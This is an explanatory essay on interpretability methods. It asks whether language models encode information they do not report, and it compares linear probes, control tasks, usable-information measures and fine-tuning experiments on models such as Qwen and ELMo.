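# How much training a readout needs, as evidence of where a model's information sits

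## The gap between what a model represents and what it reports

A language model passes through a series of internal states between the question and its answer. Researchers can record these states, and they often decode information from them that the answer omits or contradicts. The term *representation-report gap* covers any such case. Researchers who study the gap want to find where in the model the information stops being passed on toward the answer. One way to investigate this is to measure how much training it takes to get the information into the answer.

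Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, took a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness, fear and similar states, and added it to three language models while they worked on neutral tasks. Ferrara then asked the models what, if anything, had changed. The largest, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, named pain in none of 2,880 trials, yet a simple classifier applied to its internal state just before the report told pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. After brief training on 80 tasks, the model named the pain every time on 40 tasks not used in training.

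### What happens between the text and the answer

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in several dozen steps called layers. At each token position it keeps one long list of numbers, the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes this list as a shared memory because every layer reads from it and adds to it. At the first layer, the list holds little more than the token's identity. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine what the model writes next.

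Positions exchange information through attention, which lets each position draw on earlier positions but never on later ones. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains what this means for a prompt that presents a text and then asks a question about it. Whatever the model has worked out about the text must pass through the positions after the text to the last position of the prompt, and it can affect the answer only from there. Information that is plentiful at one point on that path can be useless or gone further along.

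A readout is any procedure that turns a model's internal activity into an answer. The model's own later layers are one readout, and a linear probe is another. To train a probe, researchers record the residual stream *h* at a chosen layer and position for many labelled examples, then fit weights *w* and an offset *b* so that *w·h + b* is positive for pain, say, and negative for sadness. This doesn't change the model. A good score on new examples means that a weighted sum can pick out the property, but the model itself may not compute or use that sum.

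Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, its stored numbers, by continuing training on a chosen set of examples so that the wanted answers become more probable. A run's fine-tuning budget is how much training it uses, counted in examples, updates, trainable parameters or bits. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter keeps the budget down by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. The model then uses *W + BA* in place of a weight matrix *W*, where *B* has only *r* columns and *A* has only *r* rows. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million numbers, an adapter with rank *r* = 16 has 131,072 trainable numbers, less than 1% as many. Ferrara's adapter also had rank 16 and was trained for 960 updates.

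Self-reports are hard to check because nobody has an independent record of the model's state. Injection avoids this problem. Experimenters choose a vector *v* and add a multiple of it to the residual stream (*h* becomes *h + αv*), so they know which content is present when they question the model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) used this method to test whether Anthropic's models could detect and name the injected content. They sometimes could, but usually failed.

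Injecting a strong vector into a model's residual stream also changes what the model writes, and the altered words are still in the transcript when the model is questioned. The model might be reading those words rather than detecting the vector. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that claims of introspection are premature until researchers can distinguish it from pattern matching on surface cues. A text-only control addresses this problem by giving the reporter the same transcript, altered words included, with no vector injected. In one of Ferrara's conditions, at the highest dose, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B named the injected pain in 4 of 120 trials. It also named pain in 3 of 120 trials from the text alone, so the injection result is little evidence that the model detected the vector.

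### Gaps without injection

A gap can be found without injecting anything into a model. Laubrock tested whether six models could tell true statements from false ones, including statements containing "not". Probes recovered the truth with accuracy at or near ceiling in every model, but several base models (models that have had only their initial training on text) gave answers that made no use of this information, a problem that later training corrected.

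The models did worse on a second task, judging whether German texts came from a human or an AI. They often ranked the texts backwards, scoring the AI texts as more human, although probes separated the two groups well. A bias against answering "AI" cannot by itself explain this, because it would shift every text toward "human" by the same amount and leave their order unchanged. Something must have reversed the evidence before it reached the answer.

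Some gap of this kind is probably normal. Gurnee and colleagues found that the representations a model can readily put into words form a small, privileged set on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues write in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that this set accounts for less than 10% of the variance in any layer. As an example, they note that models keep a running count of the characters in a line because it helps to predict the line break, but the count stays out of the reportable set until a task requires it.

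### Blindsight

Neurologists found a similar gap in people decades earlier. Damage to the primary visual cortex can leave a person blind in the part of the visual field opposite the injury, yet some of these patients guess well above chance when pressed about things they insist they cannot see. Pöppel, Held and Frost were the first to demonstrate this, according to *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing* (2022), and Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues named it blindsight. Their patient DB moved his eyes only roughly toward a light he could not see, but reached for it with a finger far more accurately. He could also tell an X from an O and horizontal lines from vertical ones, as *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* (2014) recounts. *The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric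 and colleagues, 2022) defines the condition as above-chance performance on forced choices combined with chance-level reports of seeing.

The same gap appears in people with amnesia and in patients whose cerebral hemispheres were surgically separated. *A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) traces modern consciousness research back to these two groups and patients with blindsight. Blindsight is the closest match for language models, because the patient's guess corresponds roughly to the probe and the patient's denial to the model's report. Its cause is disputed. Patients may process what they see unconsciously, along pathways that bypass the damaged area, or they may have weak conscious vision and a very cautious standard for saying "I saw it". *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* (2026) reports recent work that favours the second account, in which blindsight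 seems to disappear when patients can answer on a four-step scale instead of yes or no. Derrien and colleagues think that a cautious standard explains part of the effect but doubt that it explains all of it.

The match is imperfect in an important way, because a patient's guess is the patient's own behaviour and so requires some route from the eye to a deliberate act. A probe is an outside instrument, so it can succeed even when the model has no way to use the information.

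### The argument from cheap training

With X standing for the information in question, the argument runs:

1. The model does not report X.
2. A little training makes the model report X.
3. So little training could not have created X.
4. Therefore X was already accessible, and something blocked it at the output.

Researchers call training elicitation when it brings out what a model can already do, and teaching when it supplies something the model lacked. The argument is, in effect, that if only a little training is needed, it must be elicitation.

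Its conclusion contains two claims, that the model encoded X before the training and that a path from X to words already existed, with an obstruction somewhere near its end. Step 3 addresses only the first claim. Even if 960 updates are too few to create X, they may be enough to connect an existing X to the answer, in which case the training created the path.

The mismatch is worse in an injection experiment. The experimenters put X into the model themselves, so the encoding needs no argument. The small amount of training the readout needed can then only support the claim about the path, which step 3 doesn't address.

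Examples of a model encoding information without a path to report it are easy to find. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed a model's internal processing of one of nine sentences and asked it which one. They used OLMo 3 32B, whose developers publish copies saved throughout its training. After 8.4 billion tokens, a small fraction of the total training, a probe identified the right sentence in 98.3% of trials, while the model did so in 11.1%, the rate expected from guessing. In the finished base model, the probe was right in 99.1% of trials and the model in 89.6%. Probe accuracy was 37.2% even on the untrained network, whose weights were random, compared with 11.3% in a check with shuffled labels. It would be odd to describe that random network as having a blocked path from the location to words.

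A hint can lead a model to produce a word it otherwise fails to give, without any further training. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-72B for the word meaning the belief that countries should run their foreign relations without consulting others. The model answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. When told that the word begins with *u*, it answered "unilateralism" in all 20 samples, compared with none of 20 new samples without the letter. The weights were the same throughout, so whatever path led to the word existed before the hint. However, the researchers say their controls cannot distinguish retrieving a stored word from searching for one that fits both the definition and the letter.

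### Four explanations

According to the output-block hypothesis, the model already has a complete path from the information to words, but something late in that path, such as a trained habit of denying inner states, blocks the report. Training only has to remove the block, so the model should start reporting the information quickly, probably along with other information it wasn't trained to report.

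In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added accurate information about how AI introspection works to a model's prompt. The rate at which the model detected an injected concept rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Since this took no training, the model must already have had a route from the injected concept to its report. That route seems to carry limited information, however. The information in the model's answers about which of nine concepts was present rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, and identifying nine equally common concepts perfectly would take 3.17 bits. The improvement also doesn't show how late in the network the information had been blocked.

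On the missing-route hypothesis, the model encodes the information, and may even act on it, but nothing carries it to words until training builds the connection. A smoke detector could similarly set off the sprinklers without being wired to the panel at the front desk. If an electrician can connect it in ten minutes, that is good evidence that the detector already worked, but no evidence that a cable to the panel was already carrying its signal. Ferrara warns that the adapter may have created a way of reporting instead of uncovering one.

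Step 3 is false if training adds new computation. Suppose a shopkeeper has a drawer full of receipts but doesn't know whether Tuesdays bring in more than Fridays. After a brief lesson in sorting the receipts by day and adding them up, she can answer. The lesson let her produce a comparison that the drawer did not contain. A model may likewise encode the information an answer depends on and learn from a small training run to combine it. The simpler the combination, the smaller the run can be, so the success of a small run does little to rule this out.

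The remaining explanation is that the model infers its state from the visible text, which requires no access to the internal state. A man who rereads last night's message and finds it full of typing errors may conclude that he was exhausted, but the friend who received it could conclude the same. A model can likewise "report" a state by reading its own altered words, and training may merely teach it to read them more closely. Ferrara ruled this out for the trained adapter by keeping the transcript identical word for word in every condition, so that only the internal state could reveal the label. The adapter also had little new computation to add in that experiment, since a weighted sum can already read the injected content. That leaves an output block and a missing route, both of which predict a probe near 100%, an untrained model that never names pain, and a small adapter that always does.

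## What linear probe accuracy shows

A probe can score near 100% whether the model has an output block or a missing route, and researchers have disagreed for a decade about what such a score shows.

### Training and scoring a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate probe on the vector *h* at each layer of networks that sort images into categories. Each probe computes *Wh + b*, which gives one weighted sum per category, and converts the sums into probabilities. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to lower the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the correct category. This is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. Researchers normally score the probe on examples left out of its training, because a probe with enough weights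 can memorize its training examples.

Alain and Bengio applied probes at different depths of ResNet-50, a network trained to classify photographs. The probe's error was 99% on the raw image, 94% after the first of sixteen blocks of layers and 31% after the last. The decline was almost perfectly steady, although the network wasn't trained to make its middle layers readable by a probe.

A linear probe can be more accurate on a late layer than on the pixels, even though the late layer cannot contain more information about the category. Mutual information, *I(X;Y)*, is the average number of bits by which knowing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*. The data processing inequality is *I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)*, which holds whenever *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*. Here *X* is the category, *Y* is the pixels and *Z* is the late layer. The layers cannot add information about the category, but they can rearrange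 it until a weighted sum is enough to extract it. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion next to a printout of an image file's raw bytes. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the danger quickly.

Researchers take linear readability as a sign that information is easy for a language model to use, because the model also computes weighted sums. The components inside each layer begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, and the model's last step is a set of weighted sums. If a probe can pick out a property with a weighted sum, the next component could do so in one step, provided it had the right weights.

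A good score doesn't show that training put the information in a convenient form. Alain and Bengio found that layers with random weights, in a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, cut the probe's error from 8% to 2% before any training. The probe that partly succeeded on Rubin and colleagues' untrained language model is a recent example of the same effect.

### Control tasks

A high score might reflect what the probe learned in its own training more than what the vector contains. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this by adding a control task. The paper probes ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags such as singular noun and past-tense verb. The control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition in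 every sentence. Because these pairings are arbitrary, ELMo's training would not have led it to encode them. A probe can get them right only by identifying the word from its vector and memorizing that word's tag.

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with multilayer probes, which take weighted sums, set the negative ones to zero, and then take weighted sums of the results.

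| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large multilayer probe are almost equally accurate on the real tags. On the random tags the multilayer probe is more than 20 points ahead, so its 97.3% on the real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe's accuracy can also reflect what the probe itself learned, since it reached 71.2% on the random tags. Hewitt and Liang compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

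The multilayer probe also often mislabelled a singular name ending in *-s*, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as a plural name. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined one clue that the word was a name with another that it was plural. If so, the probe was computing an answer that ELMo had not computed, which is the new-computation hypothesis applied to a readout outside the model.

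Considering selectivity as well as accuracy can change which layer seems to hold the information. Linear probes for part of speech scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but their selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0. The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may be entirely due to the fact that it makes words easier to identify, since a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech.

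However, linear probes may miss some of the information a model holds. When the task was to find which word in a sentence each word depends on grammatically, a multilayer probe scored 92.3% and a simpler probe scored 89.0%. But the multilayer probe scored 93.0% on the matching control task, so its selectivity was below zero. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, one cannot tell in such a case whether the probe has exploited spurious features.

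Researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would recover the answer when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. They compared the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure (0.5 for guessing). All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

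The control task rests on the assumption that the representation doesn't help a probe learn random labels, which *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions. In that paper, a probe that works by prompting a language model scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags. This would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests had indicated the opposite. Hewitt and Liang's own layer comparison suggests that part of the problem is that when a vector makes words easy to identify, it also makes random tags easier to learn.

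### Amount of information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the whole question of whether a representation encodes a property. Let *S* be a sentence, *T* the part of speech of a word in it, and *R* the representation that a language model computes. If probing measures information, its target is

*I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)*,

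where *H(T)* is the uncertainty about the tag in bits and *H(T|R)* is the uncertainty that remains once *R* is known. Nobody can calculate the remaining uncertainty directly, but a probe's cross-entropy is never below it. Subtracting the cross-entropy from *H(T)* therefore gives a minimum for the information in *R*, and a better probe gives a closer estimate. On this view researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, and should not penalize it for memorizing.

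Their main result follows in two steps. The model computes *R* from the sentence *S*, so by the data processing inequality *R* has no more information about *T* than *S* does. If no two sentences produce the same representations, one can in principle recover *S* from *R*, so *R* has no less information about *T* either, and the two amounts are equal. Given that assumption, we know this before training a probe, whatever the model has learned. The same would hold for a network with random weights if it kept all sentences distinct.

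Their experiments show how far probe estimates can be from what the theorem implies. They compared BERT, a language model whose vectors depend on the whole sentence, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. BERT's vectors must contain at least as much information about the tag as fastText's, because the word can be identified from them. Yet the estimate for BERT was higher than fastText's in only five of the eleven languages tested, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. These results don't contradict the theorem, because the probes had too little data to extract everything BERT's vectors contained.

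The usual reply is that ease of extraction is what matters, and Pimentel and colleagues largely accept it. They call for a rigorous definition of ease and warn that counting a probe's layers will not provide one, since a single hidden layer can represent almost any function if it is wide enough. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers one definition, and other researchers measure how much information a readout of limited power can use.

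Ease of extraction is also the right thing to measure when studying the representation-report gap. A model's later layers have limited computational power, so they can't use a fact that only an enormous decoder could extract from the residual stream. A linear probe is a crude test of this ease. The later layers can compute more than a weighted sum, so they may be able to use information that the probe misses. The probe may also find information that they don't use.

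The objection applies only partly to injected states. When the text is identical in every condition, a probe that identifies the injected vector must be using information the text could not supply. But success at the layer of injection is close to guaranteed. Adding *αv* to *h* changes the probe's sum from *w·h + b* to *w·h + b + α(w·v)*. The shift is the same for every *h* and grows with the dose *α*, so training only has to find a *w* that makes it large. A high score is more informative at later layers and positions, where it shows that the difference is still present after the processing in between.

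### What the experimenter can decode and what the system uses

Networks also encode properties that their training never required. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version, they used only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so that tense could not help with any judgement. A small multilayer probe on one of these encoders still classified new sentences as past or present with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The probe's accuracy was 82.9% when the same encoder was trained on an equal number of pairs with mixed tenses.

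Most of that information came from the pretrained word vectors that the encoders started with. When the encoders started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to about 63%, again with almost no difference between past-tense and mixed training. That was still above chance, even though tense was useless for the task.

In an artificial version of the task, the encoder only had to check whether two strings began with the same letter. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter *c* into half of the strings at random. A probe detected the *c* with accuracy well above chance, although the letter was irrelevant to the task. Encoders with smaller vectors retained less of this information, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant detail when they have room for it. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that probes should not be used to pinpoint what a model relies on, and that a failed probe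 can be more informative than a successful one.

Neuroscientists had already debated this inference for brain scans. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) call it the decoder's dictum, which says that if experimenters can decode information from neural activity, that is strong evidence that the activity represents the information. They argue that the dictum is false, mainly because experimenters rarely know which feature of the data their classifier has used.

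The examples come from vision, where the anatomy is well understood. Classifiers can decode the tilt of a striped pattern from a scan of the primary visual cortex. Cells there do code for orientation, but the columns of cells that share a preferred orientation are finer than the scanner can resolve, and researchers still disagree about what the classifier picks up. It could be uneven sampling of the columns, a bias in how the cortex maps the visual field, or activity caused by the edges of the pattern. For motion, decoding accuracy is misleading. Classifiers decode the direction of motion better from the primary visual cortex than from area MT+, although most cells in MT+ encode direction and fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion.

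Even when a decoder finds the right information, its success doesn't show what format the system stores that information in. A simulation in *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* decoded numbers stored in binary by using the features of their decimal form. This works because the two forms map systematically onto each other.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) hold that neural activity represents something only if it serves to convey that information to later regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. By this standard, a probe supplies at most half of the evidence, because it can show that the information is present but not that the model uses it.

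The criticism's point about scanners doesn't apply to language models, because a probe receives exactly the vector that the next layer receives, but its point about use still applies. Training fits *w* to the experimenter's labels, so if the model's later layers are insensitive to that direction, the probe can score 100% on a difference that has no effect on the answer. To find out whether the difference affects the answer, the experimenter needs a different kind of experiment, which involves changing the state and observing the output.

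### Gaps measured in language models

Several recent studies test probes and models on the same questions. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked whether models hold more facts than they express, using a definition of knowledge that could apply to both probes and models. A scoring method gives a number to each possible answer to a question. The model's knowledge of that question, according to the method, is the fraction of all pairs of one correct and one plausible wrong answer in which the correct answer scores higher. External methods may use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, while internal methods may also use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal method shows more knowledge than every external one.

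The study covered three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. Each model generated 1,000 sampled answers to each question, and the correct answer was added if it was not among them. The internal method was a linear probe, trained on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly, each with one right and one wrong answer. The three external methods were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

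The probe found more knowledge than the best external method for every model and type of question, by 40% on average. The difference was 57% for Google's Gemma and 14% for Meta's Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. When asked to judge candidate answers, it rated "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" equally likely to be correct. The probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all four wrong ones.

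This is good evidence of a gap, but the probe scores the hidden state after the model has processed the question together with a candidate answer, and the model is not in that state when it answers. The result shows that the model's internal state distinguishes the right answer once someone supplies it, much as people recognize a name they could not recall, but not that the answer was anywhere in the state from which the model began to write "BMW".

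The size of the gap also depends on how the experimenters question the model. P(True) was the best external method throughout, and Llama's gap is small because P(True) worked well on it. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external method, but the experimenters tried only three. None of the three was trained, whereas the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions.

That last difference matters even more in *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026). The study sorted requests to an AI assistant into eight classes using three yes-or-no properties: whether the request needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes anything, as a booking does. The researchers trained linear probes on 1,600 labelled requests, reading the hidden state at the end of the prompt before the model had written anything, and tested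 them on 920 new requests. The models had to classify the same 920 requests in words, after a prompt with the definitions and four worked examples. An answer counted as correct only if all three properties were right.

| Model | Probe (%) | Best text-only classifier (%) | Model's own answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0 | 86.0 | 68.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5 | 86.0 | 59.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8 | 86.0 | 69.5 |
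| Mistral 7B | 92.5 | 86.0 | 54.4 |

The probes beat the models' own answers by 25 to 38 points. A classifier that only counts words and short strings of characters also beat the models' answers, by 17 to 32 points. It was trained on the same 1,600 labels and had no access to any model's internal state, so its lead cannot be evidence of information hidden there. Most of the probes' lead would therefore be expected if the researchers' categories are easier to learn from 1,600 labeled examples than from definitions and four examples. Some of those categories follow conventions that a reader could easily get wrong. For instance, "Find a hotel" counts as changing nothing even if the user obviously means to book one.

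The probes scored 7 to 9 points higher than the best text-only classifier. The difference was larger on 220 requests with misleading wording, where the probes scored 58% to 62% and the best text-only classifier scored 39%. One of these requests mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a need for live data, but the request already contains the number it asks for. The higher probe scores are evidence that the models' hidden states encode more than surface wording. Choo and colleagues report no verbal answers on this set, so the gap between the probes' accuracy and that of the verbal answers can't be measured there. They also point out that the models might do better with other prompts or with training.

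For Llama, the probe beat the model's answer by 18.5 points on whether a request needs outside information, but by only 1.2 points on whether the request changes anything. A general inability to put internal information into words would not explain why the gap varies so much.

Xia and colleagues compared more kinds of reader on the same items. Besides testing hints, they tried to predict which words a model would fail to name from their definitions. They scored each predictor by the area under the curve, the same measure as AUROC, in four models and two languages:

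- The model's written rating, from 0 to 100, of how likely it was to recognize the word scored 0.50 to 0.59.
- The probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether it would recognize the word scored 0.52 to 0.70.
- A linear probe on its hidden states scored 0.58 to 0.72.
- P(True), applied to the answer it had given, scored 0.72 to 0.84.

Here the model's own output probabilities beat the probe, the reverse of what Gekhman and colleagues found. The comparison is uneven, since P(True) requires an answer to judge and the probe works before there is one. Still, the result is a reason not to equate what a model reports with what it writes. The written ratings took only 3 to 19 different values, against 440 to 1,330 for P(True). Some of the information was in the output probabilities and was lost only when the model had to write down a number.

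Xia and colleagues conclude that the probe mostly detects how hard a word is, which is a property of the word and not evidence of self-knowledge. The probe passed the usual control, scoring about 0.51 with shuffled labels. But the other five models' average failure rate on the same word predicted a model's failures with a score of 0.86 to 0.93, far better than a probe on that model's own hidden states. In Chinese, four simple facts about the word, such as its length and how common it is, predicted failures better than every probe.

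They also show that choosing a probe's best layer on the same data used to score it can easily inflate the result. When they did this in an earlier analysis, probes seemed able to tell failures on words the model could recognize from failures on words it could not, with scores up to 0.71. When they chose the layer on separate data, only one of eight such probes was distinguishable from chance.

### Labels as a training budget

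The probes in these studies needed training too. If 80 training tasks count as a small amount for Ferrara's adapter, then the 1,600 requests behind Choo and colleagues' 94% should be counted as well. A probe learns from the labels which property to look for, where the experimenter draws its boundaries, and which direction in the residual stream separates the cases. A model that hasn't been trained on the task has to infer the first two from a prompt. A difference between the probe's score and the model's could therefore reflect where the information is or which of them was trained on the task. Giving the same labels to the probe, a text-only classifier and the model itself would begin to separate these explanations.

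Even with equal budgets, the probe would still be outside the model. Choo and colleagues' result for Llama combines a probe at layer 7 for processing, one at layer 14 for outside information and one at layer 16 for whether the request changes anything. The model doesn't combine layers this way. It has to produce its answer from the last layer, with weights it learned for predicting text, and the probe at layer 7 does not show what the 25 layers after it preserve.

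## Measures of usable information and of the data a readout needs

A probe's accuracy depends on what the model's state contains, what kind of function the probe can compute, and how many labels it learned from. Choo and colleagues reached 94% with weighted sums and 1,600 labels, but that score doesn't show whether 50 labels would have done nearly as well. Researchers have developed measures that separate these factors. Some estimate the most that a given kind of probe could extract with the best possible weights. Others count the labelled data needed to find good weights.

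### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to a reader. The paper motivates this definition with the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. In Shannon's theory, the messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because unlimited computing power would decrypt them, but a reader who cannot break the cipher learns nothing from them.

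They describe the reader as a set of functions *V*, which they call a predictive family. Each function *f* in the set takes an observation *x* and returns a probability for every possible answer *y*. All linear probes together form one such family, and all multilayer probes of a given size form another. The V-entropy of *Y* given *X* is the lowest average log loss that any function in the family achieves:

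*H_V(Y|X) = inf E[−log f(y|x)]*

Here *E* is the average over examples, and *inf* is the lowest value that functions in *V* reach or approach. *H_V(Y|∅)* is the same quantity when the reader has no observation and must give the same probabilities every time. V-information is the difference between the two:

*I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)*

With logarithms to base 2, V-information is the number of bits by which the observation improves the best prediction the family *V* can make. Xu and colleagues require that the reader always be able to ignore the observation, as a linear probe does when its weights are zero, so V-information is never negative. If *V* contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information.

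The data processing inequality no longer holds for smaller families. If *t* is the decryption algorithm and *V* is a set of ordinary language-processing functions, then *I_V(t(X)→Y)* is large while *I_V(X→Y)* is close to zero. Decryption creates usable information without adding Shannon information. Xu and colleagues see this as an advantage of their definition, because neural network layers do something similar when they turn pixels into features.

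### A case with two coin tosses

Let *a* and *b* be the results of two fair coin tosses, each 0 or 1, and let *y* = *a* XOR *b*, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The pair (*a*, *b*) determines *y*, so it has 1 bit of Shannon information about *y*.

A linear reader computes *s = w₁a + w₂b + c* and turns it into a probability that *y* = 1, which is above one half when *s* is positive. To be right every time, it needs a positive *s* for (0,1) and (1,0) and a negative *s* for (0,0) and (1,1). But both pairs of values add up to *w₁ + w₂ + 2c*, so it can't be right in all four cases, and any confidence in a correct answer must be offset by confidence in a wrong one. A confident mistake adds more to the log loss than an equally confident success removes, so the best choice is *s* = 0 in every case. That gives a loss of 1 bit, the same as with no observation, so the V-information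 is 0.

Now suppose a layer of a network passes on *a* and *b* and also adds their product, *ab*. Since *y = a + b − 2ab*, a weighted sum can produce the answer exactly. The linear reader's loss approaches 0 as its weights grow, and its usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit. The Shannon information is still 1 bit, because *a* and *b* determine *ab*.

This is close to the simplest case of the new-computation hypothesis. A model may already encode *a* and *b* but fail to report *y* until a brief training run adds one multiplication. A multilayer probe can do the multiplication itself, so all of the information was usable to it before that training. An experimenter with such a probe could easily conclude that the model already had the answer and only needed to be trained to report it.

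### Information beyond a baseline

Much of what a probe finds in a model's internal state may also be plain from the text. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extend V-information to measure what a representation *R* adds to a baseline *B*:

*I_V(R→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,R)*

Comparing the losses of two probes gives an estimate of how much usable information a representation adds to a baseline. One probe is trained on the baseline with zeros in place of the representation, and the other on the baseline and the representation together.

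Conditional probing, which gives one probe both the baseline and the representation, can produce a very different result from comparing separate probes. Hewitt, in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, gives the example of a four-word sentence in which "record" appears once as a noun and once as a verb. The baseline has one fixed vector for each word, so a probe on it must tag both the same way and gets three of the four words right. Another representation encodes a word's part of speech only where it is unusual for that word, and a probe on it gets one word right. Compared separately, the representation scores 50 percentage points below the baseline. A probe with access to both gets all four words right, so the representation adds 25 points to the baseline's score.

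Hewitt and Liang suspected that ELMo's first layer did well on parts of speech partly because it made words easy to identify. Hewitt and colleagues used the method to settle the question. When each was probed alone, the first layer had 0.20 bits more usable information than ELMo's fixed word vectors, and the second layer had 0.16 bits more. When the probes also received the word vectors, the first layer added 0.22 bits and the second added 0.20. Half of the first layer's lead over the second was therefore due to information that the word vectors already supplied.

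Conditional V-information is a more exact version of the text-only control. If *B* is the transcript and *R* is the internal state, it measures how much usable information *R* adds to *B* for a given kind of reader. But a positive result doesn't prove that the state contains anything the text lacks. In the coin example, a linear reader extracts 0 bits from *a* and *b* and 0.31 bits from *ab* alone, but 1 bit from all three together. Adding *ab* to *a* and *b* therefore gains a full bit, even though *a* and *b* determine *ab* completely. An internal state can likewise restate the text in a form that is easier to use, and a weak text-only reader will make this look like information the text lacks.

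Experimenters can guard against this by making the text-only reader as powerful as they can. The problem doesn't arise in Ferrara's adapter experiment, where the transcripts were identical in every condition.

### Whose access the measure describes

Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of *V* as a hypothesis about how a representation encodes a property. For the representation-report gap, this choice also determines whose access to the property is measured. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a probe should have exactly the same form as the part of the model whose access is being measured.

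They applied the principle to attention heads, the components that set how much each position in a sentence draws on the others. Their probe used the same equations as an attention head, with new weights trained to recover the sentence's grammatical tree. They estimated that an English sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its tree on average. The probe extracted 28.0 of these bits from BERT's best layer. A more restricted kind of probe, common in earlier research, recovered only 23 bits and so underestimated what an attention head could use.

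Pimentel and colleagues then examined BERT's own pretrained attention heads. None produced patterns that closely resembled the grammatical trees. The heads may each use a different part of the tree, or BERT may make little use of information its heads can extract.

The difference arises because V-entropy describes the best function in a family, while a model at any given moment is a single function. In Ferrara's experiment, Qwen alone never named the injected pain. Yet for the family of readers consisting of Qwen with every possible rank-16 adapter, nearly all of the information was usable throughout, because one of those adapters was enough to extract it. This is true whether the adapter removed an obstruction or built a connection, so V-information cannot be used to distinguish an output block from a missing route.

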